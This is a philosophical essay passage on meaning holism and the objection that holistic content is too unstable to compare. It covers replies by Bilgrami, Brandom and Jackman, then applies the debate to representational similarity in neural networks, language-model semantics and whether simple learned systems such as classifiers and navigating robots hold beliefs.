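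The problems about psychology remain, because Block and other defenders of two-factor theories mostly use narrow content to explain behaviour. Block even argues that narrow content changes whenever people learn something substantial, however ordinary. He imagines twins who grow up in separate communities, where "grug" means beer in one and whiskey in the other. At ten, the twins are alike in every internal respect, so "grug" has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whiskey, and the narrow contents now plausibly differ. So this ordinary information must have changed the narrow content for at least one twin. If Block is right, narrow content is too unstable to be what many people share when they all believe that a cinema is on fire.

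Wide content also helps less when a theory is about something that does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether burning wood gives off phlogiston, a substance they thought was present in everything that burns. If there is no such substance, their disagreement cannot depend on both sides using the word to refer to the same thing. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, by Ingo Brigandt, uses Philip Kitcher's account of this case. When Joseph Priestley described the effects of breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen, which he had inhaled. On other occasions, nothing fitted the description he associated with "phlogiston". We can therefore compare some of Priestley's claims with modern chemistry by what they refer to, but for others we have to look at what he inferred from them.

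### Contexts and communities

Akeel Bilgrami accepts that two people's whole sets of beliefs about a subject never match, but thinks this rarely matters. Suppose someone asks whether you would like sugar in your coffee. The two of you may have very different beliefs about the history and chemistry of sugar, but you almost certainly share the few beliefs that are relevant here, such as that sugar is sweet. Bilgrami distinguishes the *aggregate* content of a belief, which depends on everything the person believes, from its *local* content, which depends only on the beliefs relevant to the situation. He thinks communication and psychological explanation need only local content.

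This works less well when people disagree. If the two astronomers are discussing whether there is another planet, their opinions about it are clearly relevant, but they do not share them. Bilgrami can leave out the disputed claim and let local content depend only on what both sides accept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's behaviour in a dispute depends partly on the disputed opinion. For example, the astronomer who believes in the planet spends his nights searching for it.

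The proposal also makes some mistakes hard to explain. Suppose two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and a quiz asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. They share this belief and it is relevant to the question, so on Bilgrami's account it helps fix what they mean by "sugar". If they answer "sugar", their answer then seems correct by definition, even though much of the world's sugar comes from beet.

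Robert Brandom holds instead that a word's meaning is determined by the inferences a social group endorses, not those each member happens to make. Peter and Mary speak the same language, so they mean the same thing by "elephant" and can disagree about whether elephants are afraid of mice. But a defender of this view has to say which group counts, and whether its experts or its majority decide. Experts also change their minds about something every day. If every such change changes what every word in the language means, people can disagree with each other at any given time but not with what anyone said a week earlier.

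The difficulty is worse for rival scientific theories. If the supporters of each theory form their own community, each side means something different by its words, and the original objection applies again. If all astronomers belong to one community, it is unclear which inferences that community endorses on the point its members disagree about.

Brandom can avoid some of this by appealing to the inferences that people *should* make, rather than those they do make. If gold has a certain atomic number, everyone should draw the same conclusions about it, including chemists who have the number wrong. But people should also infer that gold is cheaper than platinum when this is true, and stop inferring it if the price of gold rises enough. It would be odd if a change in price altered the meaning of "Susan loves gold". To prevent this, Brandom would need to separate the inferences that matter to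 meaning from those that don't, or allow that some inferences can change without changing the meaning.

### Why one changed belief need not change the others

Jackman thinks these replies concede too much, because they all accept that holism brings some kind of instability. He instead questions step 2 of the objection, and he uses a comparison with a course grade to explain why.

Suppose exams count for 60% of the total, homework for 25% and quizzes for 15%, and that a total from 80 up to 90 is a B, while one from 70 up to 80 is a C. Anna and a classmate might get these results:

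| Student | Exams | Homework | Quizzes | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 90 | 80 | 84.9 | B |
| Anna, with worse quizzes | 84 | 90 | 60 | 81.9 | B |
| Anna, with worse exams | 78 | 90 | 80 | 81.3 | B |
| Anna, with worse exams and quizzes | 78 | 90 | 60 | 78.3 | C |
| Her classmate | 90 | 70 | 70 | 82.0 | B |

The classmate shares none of Anna's marks but gets the same grade. If Anna's quiz marks fall from 80 to 60, her grade does not change either. Quizzes still count, because the same fall would take her below a B if she had also done worse in the exams. Jackman makes the same point about beliefs. Peter's opinion about elephants and mice can contribute to what he means by "elephant" even though he would mean the same thing without it.

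Mathematicians call a function like this many-to-one, because many different inputs give the same output. Strict holism follows only if the function from beliefs to contents is one-to-one, so that different sets of beliefs always give different contents. Jackman notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject that refuting atomism and molecularism would not establish that the function is one-to-one. One would also need an account of how beliefs determine content, and a reason to think that they do so one-to-one.

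David Lewis made a related proposal about words such as "if". Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely linked to its meaning. We can say that people mean *if* as long as they accept at least two of the three. Four of the eight possible combinations of accepted and rejected inferences then give the word the same meaning. A person who accepts only A and B can disagree about C with someone who accepts only B and C, while both still mean *if* by the word. As Block notes, the looser the requirement, the greater the risk that some other word will meet it too.

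### A worked example of reference

The comparison with grades shows that holism *could* be stable. To show how, Jackman uses a version of the principle of charity that he takes from N. L. Wilson. The objects that a speaker's word refers to are those that make the most of the speaker's beliefs true, with deeply held beliefs counting for more than minor ones. Suppose Anna uses the word "lizard" for salamanders as well as lizards, because she can't tell them apart. (Salamanders are amphibians and lizards are reptiles.) The word might refer only to lizards, or it might refer to both kinds of animal. Jackman doesn't give any numbers, but we can illustrate his idea by giving each of her beliefs a weight:

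| What Anna believes | Weight | If "lizard" refers only to lizards | If "lizard" refers to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizards are reptiles | 10 | true | false |
| She means the same by "lizard" as zoologists do | 10 | true | false |
| The animal on the wall, which is a lizard, is a lizard | 1 | true | true |
| The animal by the pond, which is a salamander, is a lizard | 1 | false | true |
| **Total weight of true beliefs** | | **21** | **2** |

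Her word refers only to lizards, by 21 to 2, so she is wrong about the animal by the pond. If somebody corrects her and she changes her mind, the totals become 22 and 1, and the word still refers to lizards. She has therefore rejected exactly what she used to believe, which a strict holist could not say.

Anna could also change a central belief without changing what her word refers to. If she stopped having an opinion on whether lizards are reptiles, the first interpretation would still win by 11 to 2. But if she also stopped caring what zoologists mean, the second would win by 2 to 1, and her word would refer to both kinds of animal. Many small changes could have the same effect. Starting from the beliefs in the table, she would have to call another twenty salamanders lizards for the second interpretation to win by 22 to 21. Unlike molecularists, Jackman accepts that changes in enough minor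 beliefs can occasionally change what someone means.

The same method lets the two astronomers disagree. Each has a great many beliefs about Uranus that are true only of that planet. Their opinions about an unseen planet are a tiny part of the total, so both are talking about the same planet when they discuss Uranus.

### What Jackman's reply costs

Holists can use this reply only if they deny that a belief's content *is* its inferential role. If the content is the whole set of inferences, changing one inference changes the content, and the function is one-to-one. Jackman acknowledges that this leaves many holists, including Block, committed to instability. He thinks his reply suits people who hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the head. But many philosophers became holists because they wanted content to reflect how someone sees the world, and reference alone does not do this,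 as Pierre's two conceptions of London show.

Jackman allows that we may have to add *conceptions*, which distinguish different ways of thinking about the same thing. These would change almost as often as a strict holist's contents do. But he can say that two conceptions are similar when they consist largely of beliefs with the same truth conditions. This answers Fodor and LePore's complaint that holists have no shared contents with which to measure similarity. With conceptions added, his view resembles a two-factor theory, except that the web of beliefs helps to determine both factors.

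A more serious problem is that charity may not rule out enough interpretations. Hilary Putnam showed that we can reinterpret all of someone's words without changing which sentences are true. For instance, we could pair each cat with a cherry and let "cat" refer to cherries, as long as we also reinterpreted "in", "oak" and everything else to match. This strange interpretation makes just as many of Anna's beliefs true as the ordinary one. Lewis's solution was that words refer, other things being equal, to natural kinds rather than arbitrary collections. Causal links between Anna and cats could also settle the matter. Jackman's holism can allow for such factors, since it says only that all beliefs contribute to content, not that nothing else does. But the more these other factors determine content, the less the web of beliefs does.

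Jackman also gives central beliefs more weight without saying how to measure centrality. Near a boundary, the weight of one belief could decide whether a person has changed her mind or changed what she means, just as a single bad quiz can cost a student with a total of 80.1 a B. On Jackman's view, then, instability is rare but possible. This seems right, since people sometimes start using a word for something else without noticing exactly when.

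On Brigandt's version of moderate holism, people share a concept if the inferences they make with it are similar enough. He thinks that how similar they must be depends partly on what we want to explain. Early twentieth-century geneticists who followed Gregor Mendel all used genes to predict patterns of inheritance, but some thought a gene was a definite part of a chromosome, while others took it to be a state of the whole cell or an abstract entity. We can ignore these differences and say that all the Mendelians had one concept of a gene if we want to explain how molecular biology improved on Mendelian genetics, but we may need to distinguish several concepts to explain why different laboratories did different experiments.

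Similarity alone cannot settle who shares a concept. One geneticist's inferences may be similar enough to a second's, and the second's to a third's, while the first's and third's are too different. But if the second shares the same concept with each of the others, all three must share it. Brigandt deals with this by looking for clusters of similar inferences and choosing the grouping that suits the explanation. We can then compare theories, but whether two scientists mean the same thing by "gene" will depend on why we are asking. A realist like Fodor would have wanted an answer that did not depend on our purposes.

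### Does the objection apply to Glock?

Glock himself used the comparison objection against Davidson's claim that a believer needs general empirical beliefs. If nobody could think about trees without believing that they burn, then someone who denied that trees burn would not be disagreeing with us about trees. But Davidson did not require any particular belief of this kind. He held that a person can be wrong about whether trees burn and still think about trees, as long as enough of her other beliefs are right. The objection therefore counts more against strict holism than against Davidson's view.

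It does not refute Glock's own view either. He claims that a belief needs some web of other beliefs, not that every difference between two webs is a difference in content. Anna's nephew can learn that oaks grow from acorns without changing what he believes about the cat, since he already had enough supporting beliefs. But a minimum number of beliefs is not enough to determine when two people with different webs have the same belief, and for this Glock needs something like Jackman's account.

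That account gives less definite results for a small web. Suppose a dog has only three general beliefs about the things that cats run up, all true both of trees and of tall things that cats climb. If the beliefs have equal weight, the two interpretations tie at 3 to 3. The dog then sees a cat run up a telegraph pole and comes to treat the pole as another thing of the same sort. This fourth belief is true only if the dog's beliefs are about tall things that cats climb, so that interpretation now wins by 4 to 3. One new belief can therefore settle or change what a dog's beliefs are about, whereas Anna, who has hundreds of beliefs about trees, could make the same mistake about a pole without changing what hers are about. The change would not affect where the dog looks for the cat, but it would make it hard to say whether the dog had learned something new about the things it was already thinking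 of or had begun to think about something else.

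## Can content be compared between separately trained neural networks?

Fodor and LePore complained that holists cannot say what makes two contents similar without assuming that some contents are the same. Researchers can test this complaint using artificial neural networks, because they can read a network's internal states exactly and train as many networks as they like. A network consists of simple units with adjustable connections between them. An input, such as a picture, makes each unit active to some degree, and training adjusts the connections until the network gives the right outputs. Hidden units are the units between the input and the output.

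In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a network's activations. If a network has two hidden units, a picture of a cat produces two activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each additional hidden unit adds a dimension to the space. On Churchland's view, concepts with similar contents are close together, so the point for a cat should be nearer to the point for a dog than to the point for an oak. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list facts that this would explain, including that different people make much the same judgments about which things are similar, and that people recognise a word faster if they have just seen one with a related meaning.

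Fodor and LePore called this view state-space semantics. They argued that it is a form of holism, because a point gets its meaning from its relations to other points, and that it has holism's usual problem of explaining how people share concepts. Two points can be close only if they are in the same space. Anna and her nephew have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways, so we can't say that their concepts of a cat have similar positions until we know that the positions are in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Fodor and LePore assumed that each dimension would stand for some property that matters to meaning, such as how blue or how tall a thing is. We would then have to know when a dimension of Anna's space means the same as a dimension of her nephew's, which they wrote "is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

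### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that meaning depends on relations within a space but denied that comparing two spaces requires matching their dimensions. They proposed comparing the distances between points in one space with the distances between the corresponding points in the other. Suppose network A has two hidden units, network B has three, and network C has two, and each receives separate pictures of a cat, a dog and an oak.

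| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cat | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Position of the dog | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Position of the oak | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Distance from cat to oak | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distance from dog to oak | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

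We cannot subtract the cat's position in A from its position in B, because one consists of two numbers and the other of three. But each network has three distances, and we can calculate how well these correlate:

1. The average distance is 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B.
2. The distances in A differ from their average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and those in B by −0.2, 0 and 0.2.
3. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the results gives 0.02 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.04.
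4. The squared differences add up to 0.02 in A and 0.08 in B. Multiplying these totals and taking the square root also gives 0.04.
5. The correlation is 0.04 / 0.04 = 1, the highest possible.

The same calculation for A and C gives −0.01 / 0.02 = −0.5. In C the cat is closer to the oak than to the dog, so C arranges the three things quite differently. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so it doesn't matter that B's triangle is twice the size of A's. Moving, turning or reflecting a whole triangle makes no difference either.

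This method requires labels that match each point in one network to a point in another, but we don't have to list the dimensions or judge what any of them means. C's triangle has sides of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, just like A's. If we didn't know which picture had produced which point, we could fit the two triangles together perfectly by pairing A's cat with C's oak, A's dog with C's cat and A's oak with C's dog. Laakso and Cottrell labeled each point with the stimulus that produced it.

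### Networks that sort colours

They tried their method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. A database supplied instrument readings of the light from 627 samples at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell fed these readings to the networks in four codings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- **Real:** twelve numbers between 0 and 1 for each sample.
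- **Binary:** the same twelve readings written as 96 zeros and ones.
- **Gaussian:** each of the twelve readings spread over five units, with the most active units closest to its value.
- **Sequential:** only the sample's number in the database, as three digits. The database listed the samples by colour, so even this number carried some information.

They trained five networks on each coding, all with three hidden units but with different random connections at the start. Distances in networks with the same coding always correlated above 0.87. The correlation between networks with different codings was above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian codings, and somewhat lower when one network had the sequential coding.

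Some of this similarity was there before training. The real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1, so it isn't surprising that networks trained on them ended up alike. The binary inputs are more informative because they had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two.

In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with other networks trained on the same coding, but their correlation with the inputs averaged only 0.232 for the real coding and 0.333 for the sequential one. So spaces with different numbers of dimensions can have nearly the same geometry, and this geometry need not copy the input's. But networks trained on the real coding now had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those trained on the sequential coding. Laakso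 and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

In 1998 Churchland used this approach in his own answer to Fodor and LePore. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) explain in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that he needed a way to compare spaces of different dimensions because people's brains differ in detail. Without one, his theory might describe one person's neural activity but not generalize to anyone else's.

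The experiment shows that we can measure similarity this way, but it was an easy test. All the networks learned the same five colour words for the same samples. Training therefore pushed reds close together and away from blues in every network, which by itself would produce a fairly high correlation. Laakso and Cottrell drew their conclusion only for individuals who categorise things the same way, whereas Fodor and LePore were worried about people who don't, such as two astronomers with different theories.

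### Do large models converge?

Large modern models allow a harder test, because some learn only from images and others mostly from text, with no common list of categories. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that such models are nevertheless converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like two sets of shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing the things that cast them.

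Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in a vision model's space and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's space. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They reported that better language models had higher scores.

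The scores are not very high. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues obtained 0.135 with one typical pair of models, meaning that between one and two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. They argue that 1,024 images are too few. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, a car's nearest neighbours in both spaces will be the other cars. With millions of images, the nearest image may be a car at the same angle, while the nearest caption may describe the same make of car at any angle. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008. It stayed stable when they instead let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, to 1% of all the images. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show the same drop.

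Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share a coarse division of the world into categories but arrange the things within each category differently. This seems a fair reading. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as an organism's senses present it, and suggest that image models and text models have overlapping *Umwelten* rather than a single shared one.

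Some similarity measures also give higher scores to larger models even when there is no real similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that each image had the wrong one, then counting only similarity above the level that remained. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall geometry and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They found that better models increasingly place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

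You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, show that this extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, then counted how many links two models had in common. This overlap also grew with the size of the models. They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two models. The overlap fell to 35% of its original value when a length difference of about 10% cut a link's weight to 37%, and to 5.5% when a difference of 1% cut the weight by the same amount. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the overlap, but the advantage of larger models also shrank.

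These results matter for the reply to Fodor and LePore because Laakso and Cottrell said that two points represent the same thing if and only if they conform to the same set of *distance* relations. Image and text models do not meet this condition, even roughly. They share something closer to a pattern of which things go with which. A holist can still use this pattern to compare contents, but much more coarsely than was possible for colours.

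Researchers still disagree about the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off in newer language models, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found it again in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) when they replaced Wikipedia's short, noisy captions with detailed ones written for the purpose. Across 21 language models, the score correlated at 0.66 with results on a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation to 0.59. The score did not correlate significantly with results on a mathematics test, which makes sense if the shared structure comes from knowledge of the visible world. Captions can also mislead because, according to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), language models differ in how consistently they represent different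 captions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes which models come out as most similar to vision models.

With good captions, Herbst and colleagues obtained scores just above 0.3 between image and text models, and about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But they too used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results don't address the objection that fine structure shows up only in much larger collections. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement on what the models would be converging to.

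### Translation without a dictionary

All these tests rely on labels, since the researchers know which caption belongs to which image. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without them in training. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a text. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and embeddings of a million different passages from another, and trained a system called vec2vec to translate between the two. The system never saw the same passage in both forms. Its training instead rewarded translations that met conditions such as these:

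- Another network could not tell the translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- An embedding translated into the other space and back again ended up where it started.
- Relations between pairs of embeddings stayed the same after translation.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings was the one for the same passage. They did this for twenty pairings of models. In six, all between models built on the same earlier model, the embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so successful translation there proves little. In the other fourteen, the untranslated embeddings practically never matched, but after translation the right passage was the closest match between 82% and 100% of the time.

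This is a striking reply to Fodor and LePore. The system found which points corresponded by using the relations within each space, without being given any correspondences or the meaning of any dimension. Three points can be matched wrongly and still fit, as with networks A and C, but a million points presumably form a pattern too irregular for a wrong match to fit.

Both sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, which helped the system because the two sets of embeddings covered the same subjects in much the same proportions. When Jha and colleagues applied the trained system to patient records from a hospital, it ranked the right record first 60% of the time for one pairing of models from different families and only 1% of the time for another. Hospital records resemble one another more than questions on all subjects do, so this may be the same difficulty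 with fine distinctions that Koepke and colleagues found. The records also differ from the system's training passages, which could explain the result equally well.

### Are word meanings in language models unstable?

Grindrod and colleagues apply the debate about holism to language models. These models rest on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The simplest kind of model counts how often words occur near each other. In an invented example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and for "bird" they are 0, 10 and 47. If we treat each word's counts as an arrow, we can measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Cat" has a similarity of 0.61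 to "dog" and 0.06 to "bird".

Today's language models learn by predicting words, and they adjust each word's representation to the sentence it occurs in. Grindrod and colleagues argue that these models are still holistic, because they represent a word by how it relates to other words. The question is whether this also makes them unstable.

To find out, they built a counting model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of fewer than 1,500 words. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it three times. Adding the story raised the similarity of "know" to "understand" from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its similarities to the other words they list changed about as little. The nine words closest to "know" remained the same and in the same order. If a word's meaning were its exact position, the short story would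 have changed the meaning of "know", as a strict holist would expect.

The closest neighbours of "glass", by contrast, changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". Stein uses the word twice, and Hemingway, whose story takes place in a café, uses it five times. Grindrod and colleagues found the same contrast in a larger model when they added the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia. The neighbours of "atomism" changed noticeably, while those of "can" hardly did.

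They conclude that we should understand a word's meaning differentially, by its relations to its neighbours, and that meanings are then stable enough for communication. They also see some instability as useful, since words sometimes change their meaning. This is close to Jackman's reply to the instability objection. Many different sets of counts give the same list of nearest neighbours, so every count can contribute to the list even though most changes to the counts leave it unchanged. But this stability depends partly on how detailed the list is. A list of the closest thousand words, or one that included the exact similarities, would change more often. We therefore cannot use the models to determine whether the meaning of "know" has changed until we decide how fine a difference counts.

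Fodor and LePore could also ask what makes "understand" the same neighbour before and after the addition, if its own relations have changed too. Grindrod and colleagues match neighbours by spelling, which avoids circularity because it doesn't assume any shared content, but this only works within one vocabulary. Comparing two languages would require a dictionary or something like vec2vec.

Some recent discoveries seem to offer the meaningful dimensions that Fodor and LePore asked for. Researchers can train a second network to rebuild a language model's activations from a very large stock of "features", using only a few at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If each word's meaning were a combination of features, we might compare two models feature by feature. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod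 (2026) doubts that features are parts of meanings. A random sample from one small model includes features for roofing materials, aviation regulations and a keyword in computer code. In a passage from *Moby-Dick*, the main feature active at the word "growing" is simply one for "grow" and its other forms. Researchers have extracted as many as 34 million features from a model, far more than there are words to analyse.

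### Same shape, different subject

The distances in two networks can match perfectly even if the networks represent different things. Network A's points for a cat, a dog and an oak form the same triangle as three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 miles apart, and a network that had learned where the towns are could have exactly the same geometry. Accidental matches become unlikely as the number of points grows, but systematic ones are still possible. When Block's twins are ten, every distance in one twin's brain would equal the corresponding distance in the other's, though their "grug" thoughts are about different drinks.

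Scientists who compare brains with networks have a related problem. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, has led researchers to mistaken conclusions about how the systems they compare work. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, it compares how two systems arrange the same stimuli. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that without a better account of what fixes content, researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for representation. One of its suggestions is to look at how a system uses its states to perform a task.

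Two systems can also represent the same things with different geometries. A vision model might place a car near others seen from the same angle, while a language model places it near others of the same make, and both may be representing that car. Their representations would differ as Pierre's two conceptions of London do. Geometry therefore seems to measure something like narrow content, whether or not such models believe anything. Holists had no dimensions along which to compare different people's narrow contents, but they may not need any, because the distances within each system can be compared instead.

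It leaves open how similar two people's meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. Suppose a cook asks whether you like peas, you say yes, and dinner arrives with marrowfat peas, which you don't like. The two of you meant slightly different things by "peas" all along, but communication failed only when somebody noticed the difference.

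An atomist can accept all these measurements and point out that Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they knew which colour sample had produced each one. Atomists think that causes of this kind give a state its content. This point is harder to make about vec2vec, which found the right pairs from relations alone. But those relations show only that a point in one space corresponds to a point in the other. To say that both represent, for instance, a question about the height of Mount Everest, we have to know which text went into the models.

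## Do simple learned systems have enough of a web to believe anything?

Even if we can compare the contents of two networks, it doesn't follow that either of them believes anything. In two essays published in 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson saw no reason in principle why a machine could not think. He wrote that discovering Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he denied that the computers he knew of had any thoughts, largely because they knew too little.

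One of Davidson's examples is a flight that leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. We can learn this from a computer, but Davidson denied that the computer knows it, since it has no information about what flights are or where Turin is, and does not even know that Tuesday is a day. Programmers could easily add those facts, and in principle any others. Until they had added much of the basic information that people have, he would say only that the system represents the departure time, not that the system itself has this information. He also thought that computers play chess only metaphorically. A real player has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, which requires some idea of rules and of other games.

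Davidson thought that having thoughts requires the right history as well as a large enough web of beliefs, so even a machine with a large store of information could lack thoughts. Suppose a programmer makes a computer display "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in front of its camera. If the computer has never learned anything from dogs, Davidson saw no reason to think it means anything by these words, even if it is always right.

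### Thermostats and picture sorters

Dennett set a much lower standard. He held that something is a believer if we can reliably predict what it will do by working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming that it will act accordingly. He called this taking the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he treated the thermostat as the limiting case. We can predict what it does by saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C and switches on the boiler when it believes the room is colder, but we could predict this just as well without mentioning beliefs.

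Dennett also thought a larger web would help settle what a system's states are about. A thermostat's states have no special connection with rooms, since the same device could control the temperature of a water tank. If we gave it more sensors, more information and more things to do, fewer and fewer situations would fit all its states, and eventually we could say with some confidence what they were about. Dennett thought there was no exact point at which such a system would begin to have real beliefs.

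Davidson would deny that the thermostat believes anything, and Glock would presumably agree, because it has just one response and draws no conclusions. A causal atomist cannot object to the size of its web, but Fodor's test gives a disappointing result. Suppose the thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch:

1. A cold room closes the switch by cooling the strip.
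2. If cool strips no longer closed the switch, cold rooms would not close it either.
3. If someone wrapped the thermostat in insulation, cold rooms would no longer close the switch, but a cool strip still would.
4. So the link from cold rooms to the switch depends on the link from cool strips to the switch, and not the other way round.

By this test, the closed switch means that the strip is cool, not that the room is. So if a draught cools the strip in a warm room, the thermostat's state is still accurate. The atomist has found a content for that state, but must still explain why it is a belief and not merely a sign, as a wet pavement is a sign of rain.

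A small image classifier responds to more of the world. Suppose its designers have trained it to sort pictures into cats, dogs and trees, and it gives one picture 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "tree". The network's final step divides each score by the total of all three, so the results always add up to 1, and a higher score for "cat" means a lower total for the other two. This division is why the scores look like conflicting beliefs. If we learn that the picture does not show a cat, we can work out that the chance of a dog is now 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. The classifier cannot do this, because it can take in new information only through another picture.

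The classifier doesn't draw even the simplest conclusions either. If its designers added a separate output for "animal", it might give a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal" unless they trained it not to. Davidson thought that mice can tell cats from other things without having the concept of a cat, and the classifier is in a similar position. The classifier is a much better case for the atomist, since cats cause its "cat" output and a picture of a fox might cause it by mistake. Dennett could also call it a believer of a very limited kind, but saying that it believes there is a cat in the picture doesn't help us predict anything beyond the label.

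### A shut door

Imagine a small robot in a flat with four rooms arranged in a square. Doors connect the hall to the kitchen, the kitchen to the bedroom, the bedroom to the study, and the study to the hall. Engineers trained the robot, with all the doors open, to go from any room to any other through as few doors as possible. One day, on its way from the hall to the kitchen, it finds the door between them shut.

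The robot turns round. This alone does not show that it believes the door is shut, because a clockwork toy also turns round when it hits a wall. We have to see what it does on other trips. There are twelve possible trips from one room to another, and a robot that believed the door was shut should make them as follows:

| Trip | When all doors were open | With the door between hall and kitchen shut |
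|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | Straight through the door | Through the study and bedroom |
| Kitchen to hall | Straight through the door | Through the bedroom and study |
| Hall to bedroom | Through the kitchen or the study | Through the study |
| Bedroom to hall | Through the kitchen or the study | Through the study |
| Study to kitchen | Through the hall or the bedroom | Through the bedroom |
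| Kitchen to study | Through the hall or the bedroom | Through the bedroom |
| The six other trips | Straight through the door | No change |

One discovery should therefore change six trips and leave six unchanged. The trip from the kitchen to the hall is especially informative, because the robot has seen the shut door only from the hall. The unchanged trips matter too, because a robot that began to avoid all doors would not have learned anything about this one.

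Another robot stores only a habit for each room and destination. When the kitchen door doesn't open, it changes only its habit for getting from the hall to the kitchen, and now takes the door to the study. But its habit for getting from the study to the kitchen may still be to go through the hall, which used to be as good a route as any. In that case it goes back and forth between the hall and the study until it loses that habit too. If someone later sends it from the kitchen to the hall, it goes straight to the shut door. With enough practice it will get all six trips right, but only by changing its habits one at a time, so we have to test it soon after it finds the door shut.

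A robot that records whether each door is open, and works out its route from these records, can change all six trips at once. If it later sees from the kitchen that the door is open again, it can change them all back. If it instead finds that the door between the study and the bedroom is shut too, it should conclude that it can't get from the hall to the kitchen, which doesn't follow from either discovery alone. If its job were to shut all the doors at night, it should skip the doors it has recorded as shut, so the same records would lead to different actions given a different goal.

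A robot could pass these tests with habits alone if it had a complete set of habits for each combination of open and shut doors. Four doors have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If four separate switches selected the set, each switch would function as a belief about one door, so this robot would not be a counterexample. If a single dial with sixteen positions selected it, each position would stand for the state of the whole flat rather than of any one door. But a flat with twenty doors would require more than a million sets of habits, and the robot could hardly have practised them all. A robot that copes with new combinations of shut doors almost certainly has some separate record of each door.

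Such a robot has a few states that support useful conclusions and that it can correct, so it seems to have the kind of small web Glock requires. Glock might still deny that it believes anything, because he developed his account for animals, and it is debatable whether a trained robot *wants* to reach the kitchen. Davidson would say that the robot only represents the door as shut. It has some of the right history, because it learned from real doors, but it knows nothing else about doors and has no concept of being mistaken. Dennett would distinguish the two robots by how well attributing beliefs to them predicts their behavior. If we assume the habit robot believes the door is shut, we will wrongly expect it to go the long way from the kitchen to the hall.

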